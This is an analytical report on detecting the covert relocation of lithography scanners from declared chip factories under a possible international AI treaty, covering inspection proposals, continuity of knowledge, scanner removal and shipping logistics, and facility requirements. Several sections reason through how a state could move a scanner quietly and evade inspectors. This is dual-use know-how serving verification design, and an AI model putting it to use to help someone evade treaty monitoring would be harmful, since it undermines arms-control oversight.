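# Detecting the covert relocation of a lithography scanner from a declared chip factory

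## Why inspectors would count scanners, and what they need to know after a gap

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the thin discs that manufacturers later cut into chips. It shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and lenses or mirrors project a reduced image of the pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. The mask and wafer move in step so that a narrow band of light sweeps the pattern across one small field, then the wafer shifts and the scanner prints the next field. Other machines develop the resist, etch the pattern into the film underneath and deposit a new film before the wafer returns to a scanner. Making an advanced processor takes dozens of these cycles, and each layer must align with the one below to within a few nanometres.

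No other tool can print lines as fine as a scanner's at volume. Electron beams can draw equally fine lines without a mask, but they do it piece by piece, which is far too slow for mass production. A chip factory, or fab, therefore can't mass-produce advanced chips without a scanner, even if it has every other machine.

How finely a scanner prints depends on its light and its optics. The usual approximation is

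half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide an angle of light the optics collect, and k₁ stands for whatever engineers can gain from resist and illumination. For a single exposure k₁ cannot go below 0.25. With a value of 0.3, the main types compare like this:

| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch in one exposure |
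|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 7 nm |

EUV stands for extreme ultraviolet. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV scanners for commercial use, and the High-NA type is its larger and newer model. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) scanners are smaller and older, and project their light through a film of water. Fabs can still use them to make advanced chips, although the table suggests otherwise, by splitting one dense layer into several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. Chinese manufacturers have made 7-nanometre-class processors this way without any EUV scanner. The method takes more steps and more scanner hours per wafer, and it spoils more chips.

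The types also differ in number. In September 2026 ASML had ten High-NA scanners running at four customers and three more in shipment or installation, according to *阿斯麦：High NA EUV迈向量产 累计10台投入运作* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site Eastmoney (东方财富网). Standard EUV scanners number in the hundreds. Immersion scanners, which Nikon also makes, are several times as common, and many of them print ordinary chips. An inspectorate could keep a record of every High-NA scanner in the world, but registering every immersion scanner would be a much bigger job.

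A scanner count matters to an agreement on AI because the number of scanners limits how many chips can be made. Suppose an EUV scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs three-quarters of the time and has to print 20 layers on each wafer. In a year it can do the EUV layers of about 49,000 wafers (150 × 8,760 × 0.75 ÷ 20). At 60 large processor dies per wafer, that is nearly three million dies before losses to defects. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The three million figure is generous, since the rest of the fab would have to keep up and some AI chips use two such dies. But even if the scanner made only a tenth as many, its absence from the list would be serious.

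### Watching the fab or watching the machine

Proposals for international agreements on AI focus mostly on chips, because training the largest models takes thousands of them. The proposals differ a good deal in how closely the machines that make those chips would be monitored.

Some researchers propose sending inspectors to the fab. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include such visits among ten methods. Inspectors would check how many chips a plant produces and whether production follows the agreed rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a registry of production sites and continuous monitoring of fabs, with inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. They say that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, and that tracking critical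 items such as EUV scanners would likely make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years. That is a strong claim, given that they assume an opponent with billions of dollars to spend on evasion. It also depends on no other way of making the chips becoming available, and immersion scanners arguably already provide one.

Other proposals would track the machines themselves. The closest thing to a scanner count is a sketch in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), labeled as a hypothetical rather than a policy suggestion. Fabs would report their chipmaking machines, inspectors would look for undeclared ones, and portal monitoring at the exits would check everything large enough to matter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) places EUV and High-NA EUV scanners in its top tier of controlled hardware, and combines barcodes or radio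 tags on parts with audits and fab inspections. Undeclared transfers or inventory mismatches would count as violations and could lead to international sanctions.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to hold back AI that far exceeds human ability. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip plants and their key inputs. The treaty's notes list EUV scanners among those inputs. Transfers of AI chips between parties would be presumed approved, but transfers of chipmaking equipment, even within one country, would need the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, which would have to weigh the risk that the recipient will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues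 propose the stricter rule for equipment because chips go out of date within a few years, while the capacity to make them lasts. As a precedent for monitoring production, they cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving a plant if they were large enough to carry a missile.

The draft is vague about moving scanners. Article V requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad, and lets inspectors watch the move. Article VI sets no notice period for machines and leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex. It is also unclear whether moving a scanner between two of a company's own buildings counts as a "transfer".

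Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including this draft, and counted two with export controls on fab equipment, three with fab inspections, and none with both. This slightly understates what the proposals cover, because Scher and Thiergart do mention multilateral export controls on chipmaking equipment as a way to reduce the number of countries that need monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a fab has to be so large and complex. They add that tracking the equipment would strengthen controls as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Their judgement rests on how hard a secret fab is to build, but a state with declared scanners already owns one of the scarcest parts of a fab, though it may not be able to move them unseen.

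### What counts as relocation

A declared fab is one that a state has reported to inspectors, along with a list of its scanners. Relocation means removing an installed scanner from its declared location and installing it at another site. If a scanner is crated in a warehouse, it is missing and inspectors would want to know, but the relocation is incomplete. Moving a scanner to another site and returning it before the inspectors' next visit is a temporary removal.

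Some other violations resemble relocation but need different remedies. A new scanner diverted to the wrong buyer never appears on any fab's list, so inspectors would need to check the maker's delivery records to catch it. If someone steals parts, perhaps to keep an undeclared machine running, the scanner stays where it is and a simple count misses the theft. A fab can also leave its scanner in place and print chips that it does not report. The difficulty of moving scanners does nothing to prevent this, and detecting it requires production records or instruments inside the fab.

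It also matters whether the scanner crosses a border. A scanner that leaves the country normally needs an export licence and passes customs on both sides, and Wasil and colleagues list customs data among their methods for this kind of traffic. A domestic move involves no export licence or customs check, and the state that wants the scanner moved also controls the roads and the police. The 2026 dispute over whether an EUV scanner had reached China concerned a border crossing, but inspectors returning to a declared fab have to consider first whether a scanner has gone to another building in the same country.

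### Continuity of knowledge

The vocabulary for this problem comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, relies on the idea of continuity of knowledge. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* has no entry for the phrase but uses it to define other terms, including containment and surveillance. Containment means structural features of a facility, container or piece of equipment that maintain continuity of knowledge by "preventing undetected access to, or movement of, the items". Surveillance means collecting information for the same purpose, "through direct inspector observation or recording devices". A hall with sealed doors is containment, and a camera trained on the doors is surveillance. Together they cover the periods when no inspector is there.

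Bean, Blair and Pickett's *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* says that inspectors have continuity of knowledge when their information about an item is "uninterrupted and authentic" and good enough to conclude that nobody has diverted nuclear material. For a scanner, this means that inspectors can still vouch for the machine because nothing could have happened to it unrecorded since they last verified it. An inspection gap, in which inspectors have no access and their instruments give no reliable data, breaks this continuity.

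Bean and colleagues treat confidence as a matter of degree. It is highest at the moment of a check, declines over time, and drops at once when a device fails. Below some level, only a full re-verification can restore it. They multiply the factors within each method, so a single zero reduces that method's contribution to zero, and then combine the methods as a weighted average. They describe IAEA practice as stricter, because continuity is lost if either of two paired devices fails. Under their scheme, a gap reduces the contribution of every camera and seal to zero at once, so any remaining confidence has to come from another source, most obviously the difficulty of moving a scanner.

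Re-verification also does less for scanners than for nuclear material. If inspectors measure a store of plutonium and find all of it, the loss they feared has not happened. If they count the scanners and find them all, they know only where the scanners are today. A scanner could have printed chips elsewhere during the gap, and those chips would still exist. Scanners are easier to check than a powder or a liquid in one respect, because they are large objects with serial numbers, but a state could still try to deceive inspectors during the count. The IAEA's list of known concealment methods includes borrowing material from another facility for the length of an inspection and replacing missing items with dummies, and a state could try either with scanners.

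Inspectors might still catch a relocation in time if it takes long enough to complete. Bean and colleagues suppose, for example, that diverting fresh reactor fuel would take twelve months. If inspectors checked every six months, at least one check would then fall within any attempt while six months or more remained. The IAEA similarly plans around "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn material into weapon components. Its estimates range from 7–10 days for highly enriched uranium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. They assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested its processes, and they exclude transport time. A cautious estimate for scanners would likewise assume that the receiving hall is finished and the crew has rehearsed before the gap begins.

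### Friction, signature and the argument from difficulty

Friction is anything that makes a move slow, expensive or dependent on others, whether or not anyone can see it. A signature is a trace that an outside observer could record, such as a convoy, an order for parts or a lost data link. A step can have a lot of friction and little signature, or the reverse, though people easily confuse the two because a hard job sounds conspicuous. After a scanner reaches its new hall, for example, engineers have to level it, align it and print test wafers until they can show that it is fit for production again. This work, which the industry calls requalification, is slow and takes rare skills, but it happens indoors and doesn't change how the building looks from the street. Unplugging the line that carries a scanner's data to its maker, by contrast, takes a second, and someone at the other end may notice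 at once.

The argument that a short gap does little harm has four premises:

1. A scanner is too bulky to leave a fab unnoticed. (An EUV scanner weighs well over a hundred tonnes.)
2. After a move it cannot work again for months.
3. Nobody can move it without its maker.
4. Someone would see the move and report it.

If all this holds, inspectors who return after a short gap can still vouch for the scanners on their list.

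The second premise concerns only the difficulty of moving a scanner. If it is true, it protects the agreement even when nobody sees the move, since a scanner that spends the whole gap in pieces prints no chips. It does not show that the scanner stayed where it was, though, so it limits the damage but leaves continuity of knowledge broken. The first premise infers that someone would notice the move because it is difficult. Size makes a load awkward, but whether anyone notices it depends on who is at the gate. Dependence on the maker could be enough to support the whole argument, provided that the maker would refuse or raise the alarm and that no crew of former employees could do the work instead. One credible witness report would expose the move within days, but witnesses' silence is evidence against a move only if they were in a position to see it and free to talk about it.

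How short the gap has to be depends on which move the inspectors fear. A one-way relocation leaves an empty bay or a dummy, which a careful count finds. A count on return cannot catch a temporary removal, because the scanner is back in place. However, the trip out, requalification, some useful production and the trip back must all fit into the same gap, so the months in the second premise constrain a temporary removal most.

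## Taking a scanner out and transporting it

An EUV scanner is too big to deliver whole, so ASML ships every one in pieces. According to DHL's *Focus on the details*, ASML assembles and tests its machines at headquarters, then partly dismantles them for the journey. Raaijmakers's *Doing nothing is not an option* describes how ASML's systems engineers deal with logistics as soon as they start on a new machine, before they get to nanometres and accelerations.

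This matters for the first premise, that a scanner is too bulky to leave a fab unnoticed. A scanner can be taken out in pieces, one truckload at a time, so the bulkiest thing that has to pass through the gate is its largest piece.

### Getting the machine out of the building

An installed EUV scanner takes up several floors. At Intel's plant in Ireland, the vacuum pumps and the laser's power controls are in the basement. The laser is on the floor below the clean room, along with control and purification cabinets, and a beam line carries its light up to the scanner's main body in the clean room. An immersion scanner has no comparable laser room, but some of its equipment also stands apart from the main body. Moov, a marketplace for used chipmaking machines, lists a 2010 immersion scanner, still installed and running, with its gas purification system and a separate filter cabinet.

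To shut the scanner down for removal, the crew first saves the calibration data so that whoever rebuilds the machine can compare against it, then unloads the masks and wafers and switches off the laser. An EUV source makes light by firing the laser at droplets of molten tin, and the tin must solidify before anyone moves the vessel that holds it.

The crew next purges and cleans the scanner. An EUV scanner works in a near-vacuum with a little hydrogen in it. Hydrogen burns, so the crew pumps it out and flushes the chambers with nitrogen before opening anything. They let the pressure rise slowly, using clean dry gas, because moisture or a few stray particles can spoil the mirrors. They also clean off tin splashed inside the source or seal it in. On an immersion scanner, the crew instead dries out the water circuit and removes the fluorine mixture from the laser.

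The crew then drains the cooling lines and disconnects the machine from the building. The EUV scanner in Ireland has about 700 connections for electricity, water, gases and chemicals, according to Engineers Ireland's *Intel’s most complex tool, an ASML EUV lithography system, has arrived*. It also has 3,000 cables and more than a mile of hose, though much of the cable and hose can presumably stay inside the modules.

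The crew has to bolt or clamp the scanner's loose parts in place before moving it, so that they don't swing about on the truck. The stages that carry the mask and the wafer float on magnets or air while the scanner runs, and the optics sit on soft mounts that keep out vibration. A careless crew would probably do the most expensive damage at this step.

The crew then separates the scanner into modules at the same joints that ASML uses for shipping. They wrap each module in clean film and seal it while it is still in the clean room, then crate it farther out, where wood and cardboard can do no harm. Heavy modules move on air casters, which are pads that lift a load on a thin cushion of air. Rigotec's *Transport and Support in Installing ASML Machines* describes a contractor doing this kind of work at the Irish plant with a staff of 70 to 80. Intel installed large cranes above that plant's clean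 room so that engineers could assemble the scanner on its pedestal, and the cranes stay in place afterwards. A fab that has taken delivery of an EUV scanner therefore already has most of what it needs to remove one, including a route with wide enough doors.

The companies' accounts don't give durations for individual stages, so any timetable is an estimate. If two technicians need an hour to isolate, drain, cap and label each of the 700 connections, ten pairs on each of two daily shifts would finish in four or five days. Cooling, purging and wrapping probably take days as well. A few weeks seems a fair guess for the whole removal of an EUV scanner, though a rehearsed crew might need only two. Removal should be faster than installation because nobody has to align anything.

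Older scanners leave fabs under much simpler arrangements. The German chipmaker Infineon sells used ones from Dresden, and Infineon's *ASML-AT1250 DUV193nm* makes the buyer responsible for disconnection, packing, crating and delivery. ASML sells relocation as a service, with its own engineers, standard sequences and rented tooling. It is harder to judge whether a crew could relocate an EUV scanner without that help than whether it could transport the boxes.

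### What the shipping figures count

Most published numbers describe deliveries of new scanners from the Netherlands. In 2018 Yolanda van Norden, then a logistics director at ASML, told DHL that ASML's largest machines took 20 trucks and filled three Boeing freighters. Intel's *EUV* gives the same numbers for a delivery to Oregon, and also lists 40 freight containers and a weight of nearly 200 tons.

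These figures mostly reflect volume. If Intel means American tons, the weight is about 180 tonnes, or 9 tonnes per truck, which is less than half of what a large truck can carry. One Boeing 747 freighter can lift more than 100 tonnes, so two could carry the weight. The third is needed because delicate machinery in padded, insulated boxes takes up a lot of room.

Most of the published shipping figures for the first High-NA scanner count the same cargo in different units. Intel reported more than 250 crates inside 43 freight containers, carried by several cargo planes and 20 trucks, which is about six crates to a container and two containers to a truck. AnandTech's *ASML's First High-NA EUV Litho Scanner Arrives At Intel* also gives 250 crates, but 13 truck-sized containers. AnandTech published that figure as the first shipment left, and *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*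 (Middleton, 2024) describes that shipment as only the first modules. The 13 containers may have been the first consignment, or they may have been the biggest boxes, with the crates counted separately. Intel's figures are the better guide to the whole machine because Intel gave them after assembly.

The weights are harder to reconcile. Intel gives the High-NA scanner's weight as 165 tons in one place and more than 150 metric tons in another, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* gives about 330,000 pounds. All three come to roughly 150 tonnes, which would make it lighter than the standard EUV scanner, although it is the larger machine. When the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus took delivery of a standard EUV scanner in December 2024, DIGITIMES reported that it weighed only 71 tons and was 3.4 metres high. A machine that spans four floors is much taller than that, so the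 71 tons probably covers just the main body in the clean room. The figure of nearly 200 tons probably includes the laser, the cabinets and perhaps the packing.

An inspectorate would face the same ambiguity when drawing up its list. If "one scanner" means only the main body, a fab could ship the laser and half the cabinets elsewhere and still pass a count. Listing the serial number of each large module would take more work but would let inspectors detect this.

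ASML has special air containers for its largest modules. The Dutch manufacturer VRR (2022) built three types for what it called ASML's latest machine, most likely the High-NA scanner. The biggest is more than 7 metres long and 3 metres wide, and can carry the weight of three London double-decker buses, or roughly 35 tonnes. A smaller container heats and cools the other two, keeping the cargo at a constant temperature when the outside air is anywhere from −25 to 45°C. All three types fit on trucks, and forklifts can lift them.

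Comparable figures for immersion DUV scanners are scarce. The nearest match is a pair of older "dry" scanners, which use the same 193-nanometre light without the water film. Infineon lists its AT1250 at 18,850 kg and 3.1 metres high. Infineon's *Exposure Tool ASML 8" AT1200B* lists the closely related AT1200B at 8,350 kg and 2.1 by 4.56 by 2.24 metres. The large gap suggests that the two weights again include different things. The AT1200B would fit inside an ordinary truck trailer with room to spare. An immersion scanner has a bigger lens and extra water equipment, and its laser travels separately, so a handful of trucks is a reasonable estimate.

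The table sets the types side by side, along with Intel's transfer of a standard EUV scanner from Oregon to Ireland.

| Scanner | Weight | Containers | Trucks | Aircraft | Largest piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV, new | about 150 t | 43, holding 250+ crates | 20 | several | container over 7 m long and 3 m wide |
| EUV, new | about 180 t in all, perhaps 71 t for the main body | 40 | 20 | three 747s | no figure |
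| EUV, Oregon to Ireland | no figure | no figure | 35+ | four 747s | 15 t |
| Immersion DUV | perhaps 10–20 t, judging by dry models | no figure | a handful (estimate) | no figure | probably the main body |

### Intel's transfer from Oregon to Ireland

Chip companies move used scanners fairly often. According to Powers (2023), about 95% of ASML's lithography systems from the past 30 years were still in use, and ASML buys back older ones to recondition and resell. Moves of EUV scanners are rarer. The best documented one ended in March 2022 at Fab 34, Intel's new plant in Leixlip, near Dublin.

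An EUV scanner works alongside a resist track, which coats each wafer before exposure and develops it afterwards. When Intel moved a scanner from Oregon to Ireland, it flew the track over first and rolled it into the building on 12 January (Intel, 2022). The scanner followed in pieces weighing up to 15 tonnes, carried by four 747s and then more than 35 trucks. Temsamani, in *First EUV machine arrives at Intel’s Fab 34 plant in Ireland*, dates the first shipments of parts to December 2021, which would spread the move over three to four months. That start date may include the track, since Chen, in *Intel moves EUV litho track and scanner from Oregon to Ireland*, places the scanner's removal some months after the track's.

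Intel spent much more effort on receiving the scanner than on transporting it. Preparing for its arrival took 20,000 working hours, or about ten people for a year, on top of 18 months of design and construction to get the building ready. More than 100 ASML staff then supported the assembly, along with contractors and Intel engineers. Some of the Intel engineers had worked with the technology in Oregon for years and moved to Ireland to teach the local team. The scanner first produced EUV light in Ireland later in 2022. Engineers Ireland gives no matching figures for the crew that took the machine apart in Oregon, which would matter just as much to an inspector.

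It also matters whether the scanner had been installed and running in Oregon. If the crated machine had only changed planes there, this would be an ordinary delivery by a roundabout route. Intel came closest to settling this when SemiAnalysis, a research firm, asked why the company was shipping tools out of the United States. Intel replied that some of the tools going to Ireland "were previously used for technology development", and that it had moved tools between its plants for many years. However, SemiAnalysis had asked about the resist track, so the answer doesn't strictly cover the scanner.

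Chen, a moderator on the industry forum SemiWiki, wrote that Intel had de-installed the scanner in Oregon. Another participant said it was an older research machine and the first EUV system to be moved this way. An analyst, in a summary on SemiWiki, also said that Intel moved the tool from Oregon, and took the transfer as a sign that EUV scanners were scarce. However, TechPowerUp's *Intel Installs First EUV Tool in Irish Fab 34* (2022) suggested that Intel might have sent the scanner to Oregon only to test it. That article is not the most reliable source, because it also said the installation in Ireland was finished by early April, months before the scanner produced any light there.

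The difference between the two readings matters little for the question of relocation, because the scanner would have been installed under either one. Nobody can test an EUV scanner in its crates, so even a trial at Intel's standards would have meant assembling, connecting and running the machine, then taking it apart again. The scanner was very probably installed and working in Oregon, and it probably did development work there, though Intel has not said so explicitly.

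The transfer used more trucks and aircraft than the delivery of a new scanner, and Intel hasn't explained why. A used machine may travel with tools and spare parts that ASML would otherwise send separately, or the count may include more of the surrounding equipment. Intel had no reason to hide the move or economise on transport, so a crew that wanted to use fewer trucks probably could.

### What still matters on a domestic road

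Suppose a state wants to move an EUV scanner a few hundred kilometres, from a declared fab to a hall it has already prepared. The route crosses no border, and the state can spread the truckloads over several weeks.

A covert relocation would not need the aircraft. ASML uses them because its customers are mostly overseas, and it may come to rely on them less even for overseas deliveries. In June 2024, according to APM Terminals (2024), ASML sent a reticle stage, the moving table that holds the mask, by sea as a trial for a wider shift away from air freight. Sea freight usually means weeks in a container. If a part that sensitive can withstand this, it can also withstand a few days in a warehouse, although the mirrors may tolerate less.

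The total volume of a scanner's parts matters only if they have to be moved quickly. Staged delivery is normal even when nobody is hiding anything. The first parts of the Rapidus scanner arrived on 14 December 2024, and the company expected the rest in batches by the end of that month. Tom's Hardware reported that assembly would take place in four stages. *Albany NanoTech Complex acquires ASML High NA EUV tools for chip research* (Hess, 2026) likewise reported that parts of a High-NA machine had arrived in New York state, with the delivery evidently still under way. If a state spread 35 truckloads over five working weeks, it would send an average of 1.4 a day, and a couple of trucks could make all the trips. Fabs constantly receive chemicals, gases and spare parts. Intel says that a typical plant holds about 1,200 advanced tools, so crated machinery is not unusual at its gates either.

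Moving slowly reduces production. At the earlier figure of 49,000 wafers a year, each week of delay means about 940 fewer wafers, or some 56,000 fewer large dies before defects, and a temporary removal incurs the delay twice. The state can recover some of the time by ordering the shipments so that engineers at the new site can start on the laser and the pumps while the main body is still in its old bay. Even so, a state that expects a short gap has to choose between moving the scanner quietly and producing a useful number of wafers.

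The size of the largest piece is a firmer limit, because changing the schedule can't reduce it. It is at most a minor problem on the road. Fifteen tonnes is an ordinary load for a heavy truck, and although the 7-metre container is wider than the roughly 2.6 metres that most countries allow without a permit, the state that wants the move also issues the permits. Size matters much more inside the fab and at the gate, because the piece needs the big crane, the wide doors and a particular loading dock, all of which are limited in number.

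Portal monitoring could make use of this if inspectors based the threshold for stopping a load on a single module. If they stopped only loads as big as a complete scanner, they would never stop anything. Opening every crate over, say, 5 tonnes would catch the main pieces of an EUV scanner, but inspectors would also have to open crates that hold other chipmaking tools. Portal monitoring would not work during an inspection gap, so a scanner's bulk is most useful to inspectors while they still have access and can cover the whole machine by checking one or two exits.

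The modules need protection from shock and temperature changes on any route. VRR found it harder to keep the temperature steady on the road or during a wait than in an aircraft's hold. A state would need insulated containers, trailers with soft suspension, slow and careful drivers, and somewhere clean and warm to keep the modules between trips. ASML's own parts warehouses often have clean rooms, which suggests the standard required. VRR and ASML took several years to develop their containers, but partly because the containers had to fit into a 747 and work without an air-conditioning unit, which a road trailer can carry. Any state that runs an advanced fab should be able to build adequate containers long before the gap begins.

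A cracked mount or a contaminated mirror could leave the state with a scanner that no longer works, and ASML gets its High-NA optics from a single partner, the German company Zeiss. That risk might well deter a government from moving a scanner. But the precautions against damage would leave almost no signature, since a well-packed module on a slow truck looks like any other freight.

The first premise hardly holds for immersion scanners. The main body probably fits on one truck, perhaps a low-bed one, and the whole machine could leave within a day or two of being packed. These scanners are also traded second-hand, and there are dealers and riggers who already know how to take one out of a fab.

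## What the receiving building must provide

A state that gets a scanner out of a declared fab can store the crates in any clean, warm warehouse, but it needs a better-equipped building to run the machine. An ordinary warehouse has dusty air, a temperature that changes with the weather and a floor that vibrates when a forklift passes. It also lacks the headroom, the hydrogen and probably the power that an EUV scanner needs. A state can fix all of this with time and money, but it matters to inspectors whether the state has to do that work during the inspection gap.

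### A floor that barely moves

A scanner exposes each point on the wafer for a few thousandths of a second, as the band of light sweeps over it. If the wafer shakes back and forth relative to the projected image within that time, the edges of the lines blur. A slower vibration leaves the lines sharp but shifts them, so they don't line up with the layer underneath. Vertical movement takes the wafer out of focus. Tata Consulting Engineers' *Why Vibration Isolation Matters in Semiconductor Fabs and OSAT Facilities* gives 1 to 80 hertz as the range that causes these errors in DUV and EUV machines.

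Engineers rate floors against a set of limits called the vibration criterion (VC) curves. They measure how fast the floor moves, take the root-mean-square average in each narrow band of frequencies, and compare the worst band with the limit.

| Curve | Limit (µm/s) | Movement at 10 Hz | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-A | 50 | 800 nm | optical microscopes up to 400× |
| VC-B | 25 | 400 nm | lithography of 3 µm lines |
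| VC-C | 12.5 | 200 nm | lithography of 1 µm details |
| VC-D | 6.25 | 100 nm | many electron microscopes |
| VC-E | 3.125 | 50 nm | the most sensitive tools |

Most of the uses come from *Generic Vibration Criteria* by Daeil Systems, which makes vibration isolators. The movement is the velocity divided by the product of 2π and the frequency. Newport's *Environmental Vibration Criteria* puts the design goal for fabs between VC-D and VC-E. In 1983 the usual limit was about 25 µm/s, which *Vibration as a Parameter in the Design of Microelectronic Facilities* (Gordon and Ungar, 1983) described as a fifth of the smallest vibration a person can feel. The curves are only guidance, and the scanner maker's installation specification takes precedence over them.

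Even a floor that meets the VC-D vibration limit may move by 100 nanometres at 10 hertz, while chip layers have to align within a few nanometres. The scanner's soft mounts filter out most of this motion, but they work worst at low frequencies, and passing trucks shake the ground mostly below 14 hertz.

People walking about inside the building matter too. Brownjohn, in *Vibration control of sensitive manufacturing facilities*, gives a rule of thumb for the vibration that footsteps cause:

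V ≈ C / (k × f)

Here k is the floor's stiffness, f is its natural frequency, and C is a constant that engineers fitted to measurements in fabs. Brownjohn applied the rule to a proposed fab floor with deep beams and concrete columns a metre square. It gave a vibration velocity of 17.4 µm/s, nearly three times the VC-D limit, although a detailed simulation gave a lower figure and finished floors tend to vibrate less than predicted. Fab floors are so heavy because vibration limits are hard to meet. The usual design is a waffle slab, a concrete floor with a grid of ribs underneath, and the ribs are often more than a metre deep. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 1997) describes such slabs resting on concrete columns and shear walls.

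A slab poured directly onto firm ground is more stable still, so an empty warehouse in a quiet place might pass the test. But the fans, pumps and chillers that a clean room needs would add vibration. Gordon and Ungar estimated that a fab uses a hundred times the mechanical power of an ordinary commercial building. *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design* (Cheshire and Brown, 2024) explains that designers therefore put this machinery in a separate structure and hang the pipes on springs. The scanner stands on a pedestal, which must be stiff enough to resist the forces from the scanner's moving stages.

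A state can also compensate for a floor that vibrates too much by putting equipment on an active platform, which senses vibration and counteracts it. Daeil Systems installed one under an ASML inspection tool at a plant of the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong. The vertical vibration was 9.03 µm/s on the floor and 1.10 µm/s on top of the platform, against a limit of 6.25 µm/s. These are the vendor's own measurements, made with the tool switched off, and an EUV scanner is much heavier, but a poor floor still isn't enough to rule a building out.

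### Height and air

Immersion scanners fit into ordinary clean rooms, which are about 4.6 metres high. The new building in Albany, New York, that will house a High-NA scanner has 6.7-metre ceilings to fit the machine and an overhead crane for assembling and maintaining it, according to Lab Design News' *Anchoring NY’s $10B Plan*. Intel added 3 metres to the usual height to fit the cranes for its standard EUV scanner in Ireland, Engineers Ireland reported.

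The Albany clean room replaces its air more than 90 times an hour and keeps it at 20°C and 45 percent humidity. Its filters must limit particles around a tenth of a micrometre across to ten or fewer per cubic metre. Temperature matters because a 300-millimetre silicon wafer grows by about 780 nanometres when it warms by one degree, hundreds of times the permitted alignment error. A scanner measures and corrects much of this expansion and controls its own temperature more tightly than the room's, but it still needs the room's temperature to be steady.

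### Power, water, hydrogen and the floor below

The table gives rough needs per machine. The cooling figures are estimates from the power, since the companies don't publish flow rates.

| | EUV | High-NA EUV | Immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power | up to 1.2 MW | up to 1.4 MW | much less |
| Cooling water | about 1,700 litres a minute | about 2,000 litres a minute | much less |
| Hydrogen | about 600 litres a minute | no separate figure | none to protect mirrors |
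| Drive laser | carbon dioxide, on the floor below | carbon dioxide, on the floor below | small gas laser |

The average power figures above are annual energy estimates from the consultancy TechInsights, divided by the hours in a year. Van Gerven (2025), in *Shining brighter*, cites these estimates as up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours for an EUV scanner and 12.2 for a High-NA one. Other estimates are close. ASML's *A sustainability mindset* (2024) cites an estimate of 1.3 megawatts from about 2017, much of it for cooling and handling hydrogen. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, estimates that making the light alone takes about 1 megawatt. In 2025 ASML measured 5.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer exposure on a recent model, according to its *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation*. At 150 wafers an hour, that is 0.8 megawatts, and more if the machine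 runs faster.

Many ordinary factories draw a megawatt, about as much as one EUV scanner. The rest of a chip production line needs far more, since van Gerven estimates that EUV uses about 10 percent of a fab's electricity. At that share, a hidden fab with one EUV scanner would draw around 12 megawatts.

Nearly all of a scanner's power ends up as heat. If water carries away 1.2 megawatts and warms by 10 degrees, it must flow at about 29 litres a second. The water recirculates, so the site doesn't consume it at that rate, but cooling towers would evaporate roughly 40 tonnes a day to remove the heat.

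Hydrogen is a more unusual requirement. It flows through an EUV scanner at low pressure, carrying off heat and keeping tin from settling on the mirrors. *Hydrogen Recovery in EUV Lithography* (Bailey, 2023) gives the flow as about 600 standard litres a minute, or 70 to 80 kilograms a day. Semiconductor Digest's *EUV lithography adds to increasing hydrogen demand at leading-edge fabs* puts the scanner's consumption at 100 to 1,000 times that of other hydrogen-using tools in a fab.

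The hydrogen must also be pure, with less than one part per billion of water or carbon monoxide. Regular deliveries to a site with no obvious use for hydrogen might look odd, but a state could avoid most of them. Bailey describes a system from the pump manufacturer Edwards that recovers 70 to 80 percent of the hydrogen. Edwards began work on it partly because a customer had no local hydrogen supplier. A state could also make the gas on site by splitting water, which would take less than 200 kilowatts per scanner, plus purification.

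The sub-fab, the floor below the clean room, holds the supporting machinery. Edwards sells a system for this floor that combines vacuum pumps with equipment to dilute the waste hydrogen. It is less than 2 metres high and connects directly to the scanner above. The drive laser is also in the sub-fab, and amplifies pulses from a few watts to 40 kilowatts, according to its German maker, TRUMPF. Defense and Munitions' *ASML honors TRUMPF for new EUV laser* reported that a new version weighs more than 20 tons. A visitor to ASML's factory in 2019 wrote on the website EUV Litho that the laser was the largest part of the purchase by volume, larger than the scanner itself. ASML found that the power and cooling facilities for its lithography systems took up as much space as the production lines. A single-storey hall would therefore need a basement or a raised floor, and a lot of extra space.

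### The rest of the production line

A scanner can't make chips by itself, even in a perfect hall. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of kinds of machine, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, published by the AI policy institute IAPS. The resist track has to stand next to the scanner because exposed resist changes while it waits for development. Each layer also needs etching and deposition tools. Other machines clean and polish the wafer or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. Metrology tools measure line widths and check how well each layer lines up with the one below. Without them, the crew couldn't tell whether the scanner was printing correctly.

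An EUV line also needs DUV scanners. When the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC introduced its 5-nanometre process, it planned to use EUV for 14 layers, which left dozens for DUV machines. If the agreement also covers immersion scanners, a state may have to divert several declared machines to equip one working line. It could use undeclared older scanners for the coarser layers, but probably not for all of them.

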